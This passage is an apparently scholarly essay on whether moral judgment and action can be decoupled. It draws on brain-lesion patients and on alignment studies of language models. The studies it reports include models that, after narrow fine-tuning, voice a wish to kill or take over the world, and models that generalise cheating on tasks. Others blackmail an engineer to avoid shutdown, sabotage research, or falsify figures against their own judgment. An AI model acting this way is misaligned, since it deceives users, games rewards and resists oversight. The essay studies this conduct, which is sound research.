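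As a remedy, Schmied and colleagues propose reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning. Developers have a strong incentive to apply something like it, because a model scores lower when its judgments about means only weakly guide its actions. But a reversed link between moral judgment and action would lower scores only if the tasks happened to reward decent conduct.

The link from "this is worth investigating" to investigating is even more basic. Even a machine that only gave advice would have to choose which calculation to run next, so it would need some link of this kind. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the norms that govern such choices "zetetic". They concern when to investigate, when the evidence is sufficient, and when to suspend judgment. The paper places them beside epistemic, moral and prudential norms and holds that all four depend on a single architectural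 capacity to maintain absolute boundaries and suspend processing. This shared capacity doesn't show that a machine good at inquiry must also be responsive to morality, because it doesn't fix what the boundaries are. A machine could treat "never stop the paperclip line" as absolute. The paper mainly argues that systems based on optimisation can't respond to norms at all. If that is right, any skill they have at inquiry doesn't depend on the shared capacity.

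An agent needs values to choose what to investigate, but a very wide range of goals will do. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved intelligence is value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Arbital agrees that an efficient agent must rank possible experiments somehow, but says it can rank them by expected paperclips. Critics sometimes say that a paperclip maximiser would lack curiosity, neglect electromagnetism, and fall behind. Arbital replies that they are claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips in the end, a capable machine will see that and study it.

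Training can also weaken this link where exploration isn't rewarded. *When Greedy Wins* describes language models trained on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, like a row of slot machines. Some models imitated expert play and others learned from rewards. The trained models did better than the untrained ones but developed a bias toward exploiting familiar options during training. A capable machine needs the investigating link only to the extent that its tasks require exploration.

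### Which links stay free

An intelligent system must have most of the links from evidence to belief and from premises to conclusions, as well as the link from judging something worth investigating to investigating it. An intelligent agent, as opposed to an adviser, must also have the link from judging an action the best means to taking it. The parity objection is therefore right that higher-level orthogonality is false of links in general. But higher-level orthogonality still holds for links that set ends, such as those from judgments of right, wrong and worth to what a system pursues for its own sake. At least as far as logic goes, reversing these links would change a machine's ends without making it any worse at achieving them.

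A link that is free in this sense can still make a machine less efficient. In the comments on the Arbital article, Yudkowsky defended 99% confidence in the thesis. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought this was far too high if the thesis means that a machine with any goal can be almost as efficient as a machine with any other. He suggested that it might take constant effort to stop parts of a large system from drifting away from its overall goal, and that some goals might need more of this effort than others. He estimated that in a race between two projects whose productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two, a project that was 5% less productive would still win about 48% of the time, though the handicap would matter more in a longer contest.

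Christiano also thought that human values were much more likely than paperclips to be goals that put an agent at a disadvantage. An objector therefore needs to prove more than that some links reduce capability, because those links might be the good ones.

The entanglement that Railton suggests, as Dung reports it, would give the objector what they need, because reversing a moral link could then damage the links that prediction relies on, even though the two are logically separate. Parity would then be a claim about how minds develop. No grey man could refute it, because it doesn't say that exceptions are impossible. Testing it would require studying minds that have actually lost the link between judgment and action to see what else they lost.

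## Patients who judge soundly and are no longer moved

Some adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the lower forehead, seem to lose the link between judging an act wrong and avoiding it. After the injury they become impulsive, tactless and unreliable, yet their scores on intelligence tests drop little or not at all. According to a review by Schneider and Koenigs (2017), doctors in the 1970s named the condition "pseudopsychopathy" because the patients had come to resemble psychopaths.

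According to *Impaired social response reversal* (2000), the best-documented case is probably a man known as EVR. He was a successful professional until he developed a tumour that affected his frontal lobes. In the years after surgeons removed it, he lost several jobs, went bankrupt and divorced twice. But he could still say what a person ought to do, and Saver and Damasio found his social knowledge intact when they tested him in 1991. Patients like him can solve social problems that an examiner describes to them, but they go wrong when they have to deal with their own problems in real time.

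Damasio's group also looked for bodily signs of what these patients had lost. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so a small rise in conductance suggests that something has stirred a person. Healthy people show such a rise when they see emotionally charged pictures. The patients mostly did not, although a sudden loud noise still made them sweat.

A card game gave a similar result. Players make 100 picks from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but take back $1,250 over every ten cards, so players lose $250 per ten cards. The other two pay $50 a card but take back $250 over every ten, so players gain $250. Healthy players learn to prefer the lower-paying decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck. Patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the losing decks and do not sweat beforehand.

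The card game involves no moral question, and EVR harmed himself at least as much as he harmed anyone else. If his injury broke a link between judgment and action, it broke more than the link from "this is wrong" to avoidance. It probably also broke the link from "this will hurt me later" to avoidance, which a capable agent needs. EVR is therefore a poor model of a dangerous superintelligence, but he may still show that sound judgment can occur without the motivation to act on it.

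### Roskies and her critics

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, argued that such patients refute strong internalism. That view holds that moral judgment always motivates, so one person who makes a moral judgment and has no motivation to act on it is enough to refute it. Internalists could defend a weaker claim, but she thought that any version consistent with these patients would be too weak to be interesting.

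In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) explains the condition as a disconnection. Thinking about a moral claim normally activates the brain's emotional and motivational systems, which lead to action. The damage cuts that pathway but leaves the beliefs in place. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones. Nobody doubts that these people believe what they remember. On her view, the connection between moral belief and motive depends on how the brain is wired, which is very close to the reply's account of trained systems.

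Michael Cholbi, the philosopher Roskies was answering, accepts that the patients make moral judgments, understand moral concepts, reason normally with them, and are not moved. But he doubts that they have moral beliefs. He thinks they may only be reasoning from suppositions, as an atheist can work out what follows from a religious doctrine. Roskies replies that a person who held only "if enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong" couldn't say whether selling people is wrong, but the patients give the usual answer. An atheist could also answer by reporting what believers think, but Cholbi agrees that the patients aren't merely reporting other people's morality.

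Cholbi also argues that beliefs show in conduct and feeling as well as in words, so a patient's conduct may outweigh what the patient says. The argument depends on how strictly conduct has to fit belief. If believing that an act is right always requires being motivated to do it, Cholbi has assumed the internalism he is defending, but if believers are only usually motivated, the patients may be exceptions. Roskies adds that on the strict version nobody could act against their judgment.

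Cholbi's most original argument is that the patients can't reliably tell what other people believe, so we shouldn't trust their reports of their own beliefs. Roskies points out that they pass the standard tests of understanding that another person's belief can be false. They do badly at spotting a faux pas, which also requires a sense of how a remark will make someone feel.

Roskies seems right that the patients have moral beliefs, but it is less clear that they have no motivation, as she and Cholbi both assume. Kennett and Fine, in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, deny that her evidence undermines internalism, and one of the replies Roskies attributes to them is that the patients are motivated. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* explains, strong internalists allow self-interest to override the motivation, so a man could break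 every promise and still feel a slight pull to keep each one. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) proposes that the patients are less motivated because they form weaker judgments about what they ought to do.

The sweat tests don't settle the matter. In *Normative Judgement, Normative Motivation and the Case of VM Patient*, Yang objects that skin conductance may not measure motivation at all. Most people, for example, are motivated to pay their electricity bill but don't sweat when they do it.

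Effort is a more direct measure. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) studied 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle hard for two to ten credits. The credits became money, which went to an anonymous stranger on half the trials. The ventromedial patients were as willing as the others to work for themselves, but they earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either comparison group. When they did choose to work for the stranger, they squeezed hard enough 87% of the time, compared with 95% when they worked for themselves. Healthy people succeeded about 97% of the time in both cases.

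So these patients were less motivated to help, but still motivated. This weakens Roskies's claim that they are living counterexamples to strong internalism, which is compatible with a small amount of motivation. The result is more useful to the defender of the orthogonality thesis, who needs only that a link can weaken while ability stays the same. The three groups did not differ in cognitive ability, and the patients maintained their effort when working for themselves. EVR's history couldn't show this, because he looked after himself so badly. However, Lockwood and colleagues did not ask the patients whether they ought to help the stranger, so the experiment doesn't establish that the patients judged the matter as healthy people do.

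### How sound are the judgments?

*Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, a review, reports that in hard cases, adults with ventromedial damage are more likely than others to approve of harming one person to benefit a greater number. They also lack the skin response that healthy people tend to show when they face such dilemmas. Their approval is hardly a sign of moral ignorance, since utilitarian philosophers have defended the same answer for two centuries.

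Other differences look more like mistakes. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) found that the damage affects how patients judge harmful intentions, even in plain cases such as attempted murder. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) found that a group of 20 patients was worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone who can't tell that a colleague is upset may treat her badly without any failure of motivation.

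It is fair to object that the injury altered some judgments as well as their link to action, but these errors seem too narrow to explain the whole change in conduct. Misjudging attempted murder does not explain why EVR went bankrupt. Patients injured as adults also answer simple questions about cheating or hurting someone for personal gain much as everyone else does.

### Damage in infancy

If the link only carried judgments into action, breaking it early in life should leave a child who knows what is right but doesn't do it. The few known cases look worse. Roskies relies on two patients whom Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described in 1999. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other's right frontal lobe when he was three months old. Both seemed to recover well, but when Anderson and colleagues studied them, at 20 and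 23, they had long histories of lying, stealing and violence, and neither showed guilt. Both had grown up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings had turned out well.

Their memory, language and arithmetic were normal, but unlike patients injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about moral questions. When given dilemmas such as that of a man who must steal a drug to save his wife's life, they mainly asked how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also thought of few ways to resolve conflicts between people. Anderson and colleagues had studied more than 25 patients injured as adults, who generally did not steal or attack people, and when their behavior hurt someone, it was usually themselves.

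A later Iowa study compared more people by age at injury. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) reports that Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues gave participants 50 imaginary situations. People injured before the age of five approved most often of selfish acts, such as harming an annoying boss. Those injured at school age approved less often, and those injured as adults, like healthy people, rarely approved. The early-injured patients usually did approve of lying to save others from harm, so they had some grasp of other people's welfare but gave it too little weight against their own interests.

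This test is hard to interpret because its questions took the form "Would you … in order to …?" Someone who says he would harm his boss may be accurately predicting his own behavior while knowing it would be wrong. Anderson and colleagues asked directly whether an act was right or wrong, and why, so their evidence about judgment is clearer, though it comes from only two people.

The accounting program suggests how one broken link could produce both patterns. In the version where training could change both k, which set the program's judgments, and the link weight w, rewards for conduct changed k in proportion to w. A program with w = 1 that earns rewards for honest reports learns to judge honest acts right. If someone later sets w to 0, the program stops acting on its judgment but k stays where it was, much like the effect of an injury in adulthood. If w is 0 from the start, much like an injury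 in infancy, no amount of reward or punishment for conduct teaches the program that honesty is right.

A learner may therefore need the link to acquire moral judgment but not to retain it. Similarly, in Roskies's model, people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts but not to keep or use them. A defender of higher-level orthogonality can accept this, because a machine might learn to judge well while its link works and have the link weakened afterwards.

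Some learners may not need the link. A program with w = 0 could still learn k by copying people's answers to moral questions. The two Iowa patients had plenty of opportunity to learn this way, and it wasn't enough, but a machine trained on a vast amount of text might succeed.

Adults with ventromedial damage also have some trouble learning on other people's behalf. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, had 28 patients choose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%. When the winnings went to another person, the patients chose the better symbol 57% of the time. This was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, though it was close enough to the threshold that they may have learned a little. They did better when the points went to nobody. Indifference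 to the stranger doesn't easily explain this, since the patients had even less reason to care about points that nobody received. Their trouble was in learning which symbol paid, and a person can be bad at that while knowing that generosity is good.

### How much the injuries can show

The contrast between early and adult damage rests on very few people. If only 22% of infants with such injuries grew up with impaired moral reasoning, a researcher who studied two of them would still find it in both about 5% of the time. Selection bias weakens the evidence further, because some early-injured patients came to doctors' attention through their bad behavior, and a child with the same injury who grew up kind might never have entered a study.

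Early damage may also do more than cut one link. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* raises the possibility that distant parts of the brain need this region to develop normally. A small early injury could then disturb a large network, and that disturbance might cause the child's poor moral reasoning. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review, supports the general pattern that earlier injuries do less harm to general cognition and more to social and moral reasoning.

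Even in adults, the region is too varied for an injury to count as the removal of a single part. Lockwood and colleagues found that patients with damage to its inner surface were less willing to help others. Patients with damage further to the side were more willing than those with damage elsewhere in the region. An average over 25 patients mixes these two patterns, and a study of a single patient such as EVR can't separate them.

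### Psychopaths and Railton's conjecture

Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are real amoralists, as Dung suggests they might be. One common test is whether someone can distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most children recognise that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. Cholbi compares ventromedial patients to psychopaths, who seem unable to make this distinction, but Roskies answers that the patients can make it. Some philosophers doubt that the experiments on psychopaths are reliable enough to support any conclusion about what they understand.

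*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* argues that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them, and that they use moral language to manipulate people or to appear to conform. If so, they resemble the patients injured in infancy more than they resemble EVR. They would be people who never fully learned to judge, so they wouldn't be examples of sound judgment without motive. Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that psychopaths gave the same kind of self-serving answers as the early-injured patients, which fits this reading. But their test is ambiguous here too, because a psychopath who says he would cheat may understand as well as anyone that cheating is wrong.

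Psychopaths' cognitive deficits are also part of Railton's evidence for his suggestion that moral sensitivity is entangled with general problem-solving. In the 2020 passage that Dung quotes, Railton conjectures a "root connection" between responding to evidence and responding to ethical considerations, so that neither capacity may develop fully without the other. The conjecture does not rule out building a superintelligence in some other way.

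The adult injuries count against the idea that removing moral sensitivity must damage other abilities. Lockwood's patients became less willing to work for others without falling behind the comparison groups in cognitive ability. The evidence on development is more mixed. The two patients injured in infancy acquired normal language and memory without normal moral reasoning, which counts against a strong dependence between moral learning and other learning. But both also did badly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and both kept choosing the losing decks in the card game. These are failures of means-ends reasoning, which is what Bostrom calls intelligence. Railton could reply that these patients never reached the full development he was talking about.

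His conjecture would threaten the orthogonality thesis more if moral learning and skilled planning depended on each other in any learner. The injuries can't show that, because one brain region may serve both purposes in people as a result of how human brains evolved. Damage to that region would then harm both abilities even if neither depended on the other.

The injuries also provide no example of a reversed link. Judging an act wrong did not make EVR seek it out, and Lockwood's patients earned less for the stranger without trying to make the stranger lose. Damage can weaken a connection built during development, but a mind drawn to acts because they are wrong would need a connection that these patients never had.

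## Language models retrained on narrow tasks and on reasons

Language models are a more direct test of the reply from learned links than brain injuries, because training can create links between judgment and action as well as weaken them. A researcher can also retrain one copy of a model and compare it with an unchanged copy, which was impossible with EVR.

Betley and colleagues made the best-known comparison of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned several chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, some of the models gave vicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o expressed a willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.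 "Emergent misalignment" is now the usual name for this spread from a narrow task to broad misconduct.

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison groups, one on secure code and one on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misconduct didn't spread in either group. So neither retraining nor flawed code was enough by itself. Misconduct spread when the examples showed an assistant inserting a flaw without telling the user, who hadn't asked for one.

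The effect is real but smaller than its fame suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had preregistered. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 23 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13 points on their own benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences. They also tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two training runs. When DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on secure code, it completed a sentence about being betrayed by someone trusted by saying it would end the friendship. When it had been trained on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun.

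### Permission to cheat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar pattern. During reinforcement learning, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, earning rewards without doing the work properly, and then also misbehaved in unrelated situations. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its misconduct spread much less.

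This method, called inoculation prompting, also reduces misalignment from fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which it cut the rate of misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring much of the misconduct back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, in other settings, the method made two of six models more likely to comply with explicit requests for the behavior it was meant to prevent.

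Permission matters because it changes whether the act is wrong. Writing flawed code for a security class is fine, and so is using a loophole that the examiner has invited everyone to use. A model with sound judgment and a link that led it to do what it judged right could have given all the permitted answers, so training on them put little pressure on its judgment or the link. Without permission, the same model would have declined, so training had to change something to get the answers. It could have changed the model's judgment that deceiving users is wrong, the link from that judgment to action, or only a habit of writing code. It is unlikely that only a coding habit changed, because the effects spread to other subjects.

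The contrast also suggests that the original models distinguished helping a teacher from deceiving a customer, since otherwise the framing should have made no difference. This is some evidence that they had states resembling moral judgments before the retraining, but it doesn't show what happened to those states afterwards.

### Why misconduct spreads

One explanation, the Persona Selection Model, is that a language model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects among them. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) describe it in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. An assistant that slips flaws into people's code is probably malicious in other ways too, because people who do one malicious thing are more likely to do others. In this theory, training on flawed code therefore strengthens the whole malicious character.

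Bayes's rule, applied to invented numbers, shows how this could work, though real training doesn't follow the rule exactly. Suppose a model initially assigns a 98.9% probability that the character it should play is decent, 1% that it is malicious in general, and 0.1% that it is decent except when writing code. A decent character writes flawed code 5% of the time, and each of the other two does so 50% of the time. The model is then trained on a series of flawed answers.

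| Flawed answers seen | Decent | Malicious in general | Decent except in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 90.8% | 9.1% |

General malice starts out ten times as likely as malice confined to code, and training on any number of flawed answers leaves that ratio unchanged, because both characters are equally likely to give those answers. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, all three characters will supply it, so training on it doesn't change their relative odds.

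In principle, a trainer could separate the two bad characters by adding examples from outside programming. Suppose the generally malicious character behaves decently in half of these examples, and the character that is malicious only in code does so in 95% of them. After ten decent examples, the second character is about 61 times as likely as the first. The accounting program's accidental aversion to profit had a similar fix, which was to add a second case where the right action was also profitable.

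Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. How misalignment spreads therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned, which fits this account.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training and returns the model toward its original state. Schreiber and Goldstein's results give this some support, because the models that began better aligned deteriorated more. But they also trained base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Two of these became misaligned in one training run, although they had much less safety training to lose. Erosion may explain part of the effect, but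 the insecure code also seems to have introduced new misalignment in some models.

Both explanations are compatible with a change in the model's judgment and with a change in the link between its judgment and its actions. A malicious character may believe that cruelty is justified, or may know that it isn't and not care.

### Whether the verdicts changed

To tell these apart, researchers would need to ask the retrained models which acts are right, separately from testing what they do. Betley's questions don't do this, because a model's answer that it would like to rule the world shows something about its inclinations but not whether it thinks ruling the world would be right. The unfinished sentences in Schreiber and Goldstein's benchmark have the same limitation. There seems to be no published comparison of moral verdicts between the models that learned to cheat with permission and those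 that learned to without it.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) come closest in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test in which respondents rate how well statements about matters such as care, fairness and loyalty describe their views.

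On the questionnaire's adjusted scale, −0.5 is the moral outlook that the original models favored, 0.5 is its opposite, and 0 is no preference.

| Measure | Original | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: harmfulness (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia: moral outlook | −0.17 | 0.09 | −0.30 |
| Code: harmfulness (0 to 1) | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code: moral outlook | −0.17 | −0.29 | −0.12 |

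Training on wrong trivia answers worsened the models' conduct and also changed their answers to the moral questions. The training seems to have altered their judgment, so the objector can say that they were making a mistake. But the average answer moved only slightly past neutral, though answers about care and harm shifted more. Alternatively, a model trained on 800 wrong answers may have learned to answer everything wrongly, including questions about ethics, without any change in the state that produces its judgments.

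Training on insecure code had a different effect. The models became more harmful, while their average answers on the questionnaire moved slightly further toward the outlook of the original models. If the questionnaire measured judgment well, this would look like a change in the link between judgment and action, because the models behaved worse while their verdicts stayed much the same. But Vaugrante and colleagues advise against relying on the questionnaire because some of its items are ambiguous for a language model, and models trained on insecure code often replied with irrelevant or random text, such as instructions about code.

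Models' descriptions of themselves show a similar split. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, on six kinds of bad example and asked each version 350 questions ten times. They counted a question as answered harmfully if any of the ten responses was harmful. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI and asked which one it resembled.

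| Bad examples | Questions answered harmfully | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The models trained on security and legal advice were about as harmful as those trained on medical advice, but they always identified with the aligned AI. Weckauff and colleagues also showed each model one of its own responses beside a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code model chose its own response 97% of the time when that response was nearly harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. To reject its harmful responses so often, the model must have been able to tell them from harmless ones. That ability could be part of a sound judgment that no longer controls conduct. But saying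 it wouldn't write a response isn't the same as judging that writing it would be wrong, and a model may have learned to describe itself favourably without judging anything.

The moral verdicts themselves change in some cases. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to show antisocial personality traits. After training in Machiavellianism, a manipulative and self-interested outlook, models endorsed the harmful act in 54% of dilemmas where utilitarian and duty-based ethics both reject it, significantly more often than before the training. A person who gave such answers would usually count as having bad moral judgment.

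Better evidence for a change in the link comes from a study that wasn't about emergent misalignment. As mentioned earlier, Reblitz-Richardson asked models separately what was right and what they would do. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office and enters its average emergency-room wait. The state board pays the hospital a bonus if the wait is under thirty minutes, and the director has said the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. The true figure is thirty-eight minutes. OLMo-3, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. But when told that it was Dana, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

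Across the scenarios that passed Reblitz-Richardson's screening, OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment about one time in five, more often than when the scenario contained no temptation. The two training recipes mentioned earlier both started from the same pretrained version of Llama 3.1, but Meta's left a gap between judgment and action, while the one from the research institute Ai2 left no detectable gap. So later training can affect how closely a model's actions follow its judgments, even when pretraining is the same.

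The test weakens this conclusion slightly because it let the models reason before giving a verdict but made them choose an action immediately. When Reblitz-Richardson let them think about the stakes before acting, they moved back toward their own verdicts. But in some further scenarios, where following a written rule would harm an absent third party, deliberation moved OLMo-3 toward the rule. Deliberation seems to have strengthened the link between judging that an action breaks the rule and avoiding it, which differs from the link between judging that an action is wrong and avoiding it.

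In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set at most about one in 100,000 of a model's parameters to zero. The model became much less able to produce harmful responses, but it could still recognise a harmful request and explain the danger. Recognising harm and producing it therefore depend on partly different parts of the network, so training could in principle change a model's conduct more than its judgment, or the reverse.

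None of these models provides a clear example of a reversed link. Dana's stand-in falsified the figure because of the bonus, not because falsifying it was wrong. Even with a positive link, the accounting program would do the same if the temptation were large enough.

### Training on reasons

The experiments so far mostly made models worse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to make one better. In earlier tests set in fictional situations, some AI models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

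| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with good conduct and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests made surprisingly little difference. The examples worked much better when the AI also gave ethical reasons for its choice. Examples in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice about it worked as well as 28 times as much text about cases like the tests.

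The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Before training on the advice, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no further training. Training on the advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit of its behavior, which training on cases like the tests had not reliably done.

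Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and they weren't written to be about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for advice, because the models started from a different point. In a related experiment, the gains from such documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

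The advice examples contain judgments and reasons but no actions by the AI, so the simplest explanation is that this training improved the model's judgment rather than changing the link between its judgment and its actions. If so, the model's conduct improved because the existing link already led it to do what it judged right, which would be encouraging for anyone hoping to make a machine safer by teaching it ethics.

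The model's written explanations partly support this account. In one example from before the training, it called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because its main instruction was to serve American interests. After training on the advice, it called the same act manipulative and unethical and refused, so its verdict changed along with its conduct. But the training examples contained many such explanations, so producing one isn't independent evidence of why the model acted as it did. Kutasov and colleagues don't report asking it, before and after training, what a different AI in the same position ought to do. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the training also strengthened the link between judgment and action, or made the model more likely to play a character in whom that link is strong.

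They did find that models which recalled the constitution better also expressed its values more fully in answers to open questions, and blackmailed less. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe. A model might therefore learn what Claude ought to judge without making the judgment itself, much as the caterer knew which foods her guests thought forbidden.

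In some training examples, Kutasov and colleagues also placed an instruction to stop at nothing before an answer in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misconduct further, presumably because the model practised behaving well despite pressure to do otherwise. The instruction made good conduct stronger evidence of the model's character, whereas the permission to cheat in inoculation prompting made bad conduct weaker evidence of it.

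Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained on cases like the tests, but it is harder to reconcile with their results for advice and stories. It is also harder to reconcile with *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that AI agents found training methods to reduce ten separate failures, including deception and flattery. The improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't used and to models more than four times as large.

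These findings can all be correct. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and Kutasov and colleagues reached their best dataset after trying many that did worse. *Model Spec Midtraining*, a related Anthropic study, also found that models generalized better from alignment training when they were first trained to understand the document describing their intended behavior. Alignment training can generalize well, but a reasonable-looking dataset is not enough reason to expect that it will.

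A few thousand bad examples can make a model behave badly everywhere, while ten thousand good ones barely improve it. This asymmetry may arise partly because good conduct is weaker evidence of character. A decent AI refuses to blackmail someone, but so does a ruthless one that expects to be caught. Few assistants would hide flaws in a customer's code unless they were malicious or careless. Reasons help distinguish the decent AI from the merely cautious one, which could explain why including them made such a difference. Still, the good and bad examples came from experiments on different models with different tests, so the asymmetry may be smaller than it looks.

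### One link at a time

The experiments show that training could have made these models behave differently. Training on a tiny fraction of the amount of text used in their pretraining made GPT-4o behave worse and Claude Sonnet 4 behave better. The best evidence about the links between judgment and action comes from Reblitz-Richardson's pair of Llama models, which differed in how far they acted on their own judgments.

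Higher-level orthogonality also requires that one link can differ while the rest stay the same. Emergent misalignment suggests that links change together. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to try to teach a narrow bad task without misalignment spreading. They found no strong run in which a model learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues found that different bad tasks share some of the parameters behind emergent misalignment. In most cases, removing the parameters identified from one task also reduced the spread from another. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which misconduct spread after narrow fine-tuning under all four kinds of pretraining data they tried, including the kind that produced the best-behaved model before fine-tuning.

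Models can sometimes learn a narrow bad task without the general misconduct. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that the coding skill usually came before the misconduct. By stopping early, they could avoid the misconduct and keep an average of 93% of the skill. In five of the seven training runs where misconduct had appeared, the model kept at least 90%. Zhang and colleagues were looking for models that had learned the task fully, so the two results may not conflict. Models may be able to learn most of a bad task without becoming bad in general, but the last few percent may be hard to learn that way. Orgad and colleagues used a more drastic method, removing certain parameters before fine-tuning. The models still learned the narrow task but misbehaved less elsewhere.

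Some remedies that seem to work only hide the misconduct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes three that reduced misconduct overall, after which it could still reappear in particular contexts, some of them harmless. It also notes that early stopping removed the misconduct from one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models but only suppressed it in another.

The bundles also differ from one another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misconduct in eight open-weight models after training on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misconduct could behave badly in very different ways. Together with the split that Weckauff and colleagues found in how models describe themselves, this suggests that links vary in groups, which depend on the model and the examples, rather than all switching together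 between good and evil.

The objector needs links to depend on intelligence and not merely on each other, so a bundle of links doesn't by itself support the objection. Suppose a model has ten moral links, each pointing toward or away from what it judges right. If the links vary independently, there are 1,024 possible sets, and if they all move together, there are two. In both cases, a model of any given ability could have the good set or its opposite. Bundling shrinks the range of possible goals, which matters to a thesis about "more or less any" goal, but it doesn't make more intelligent models morally better.

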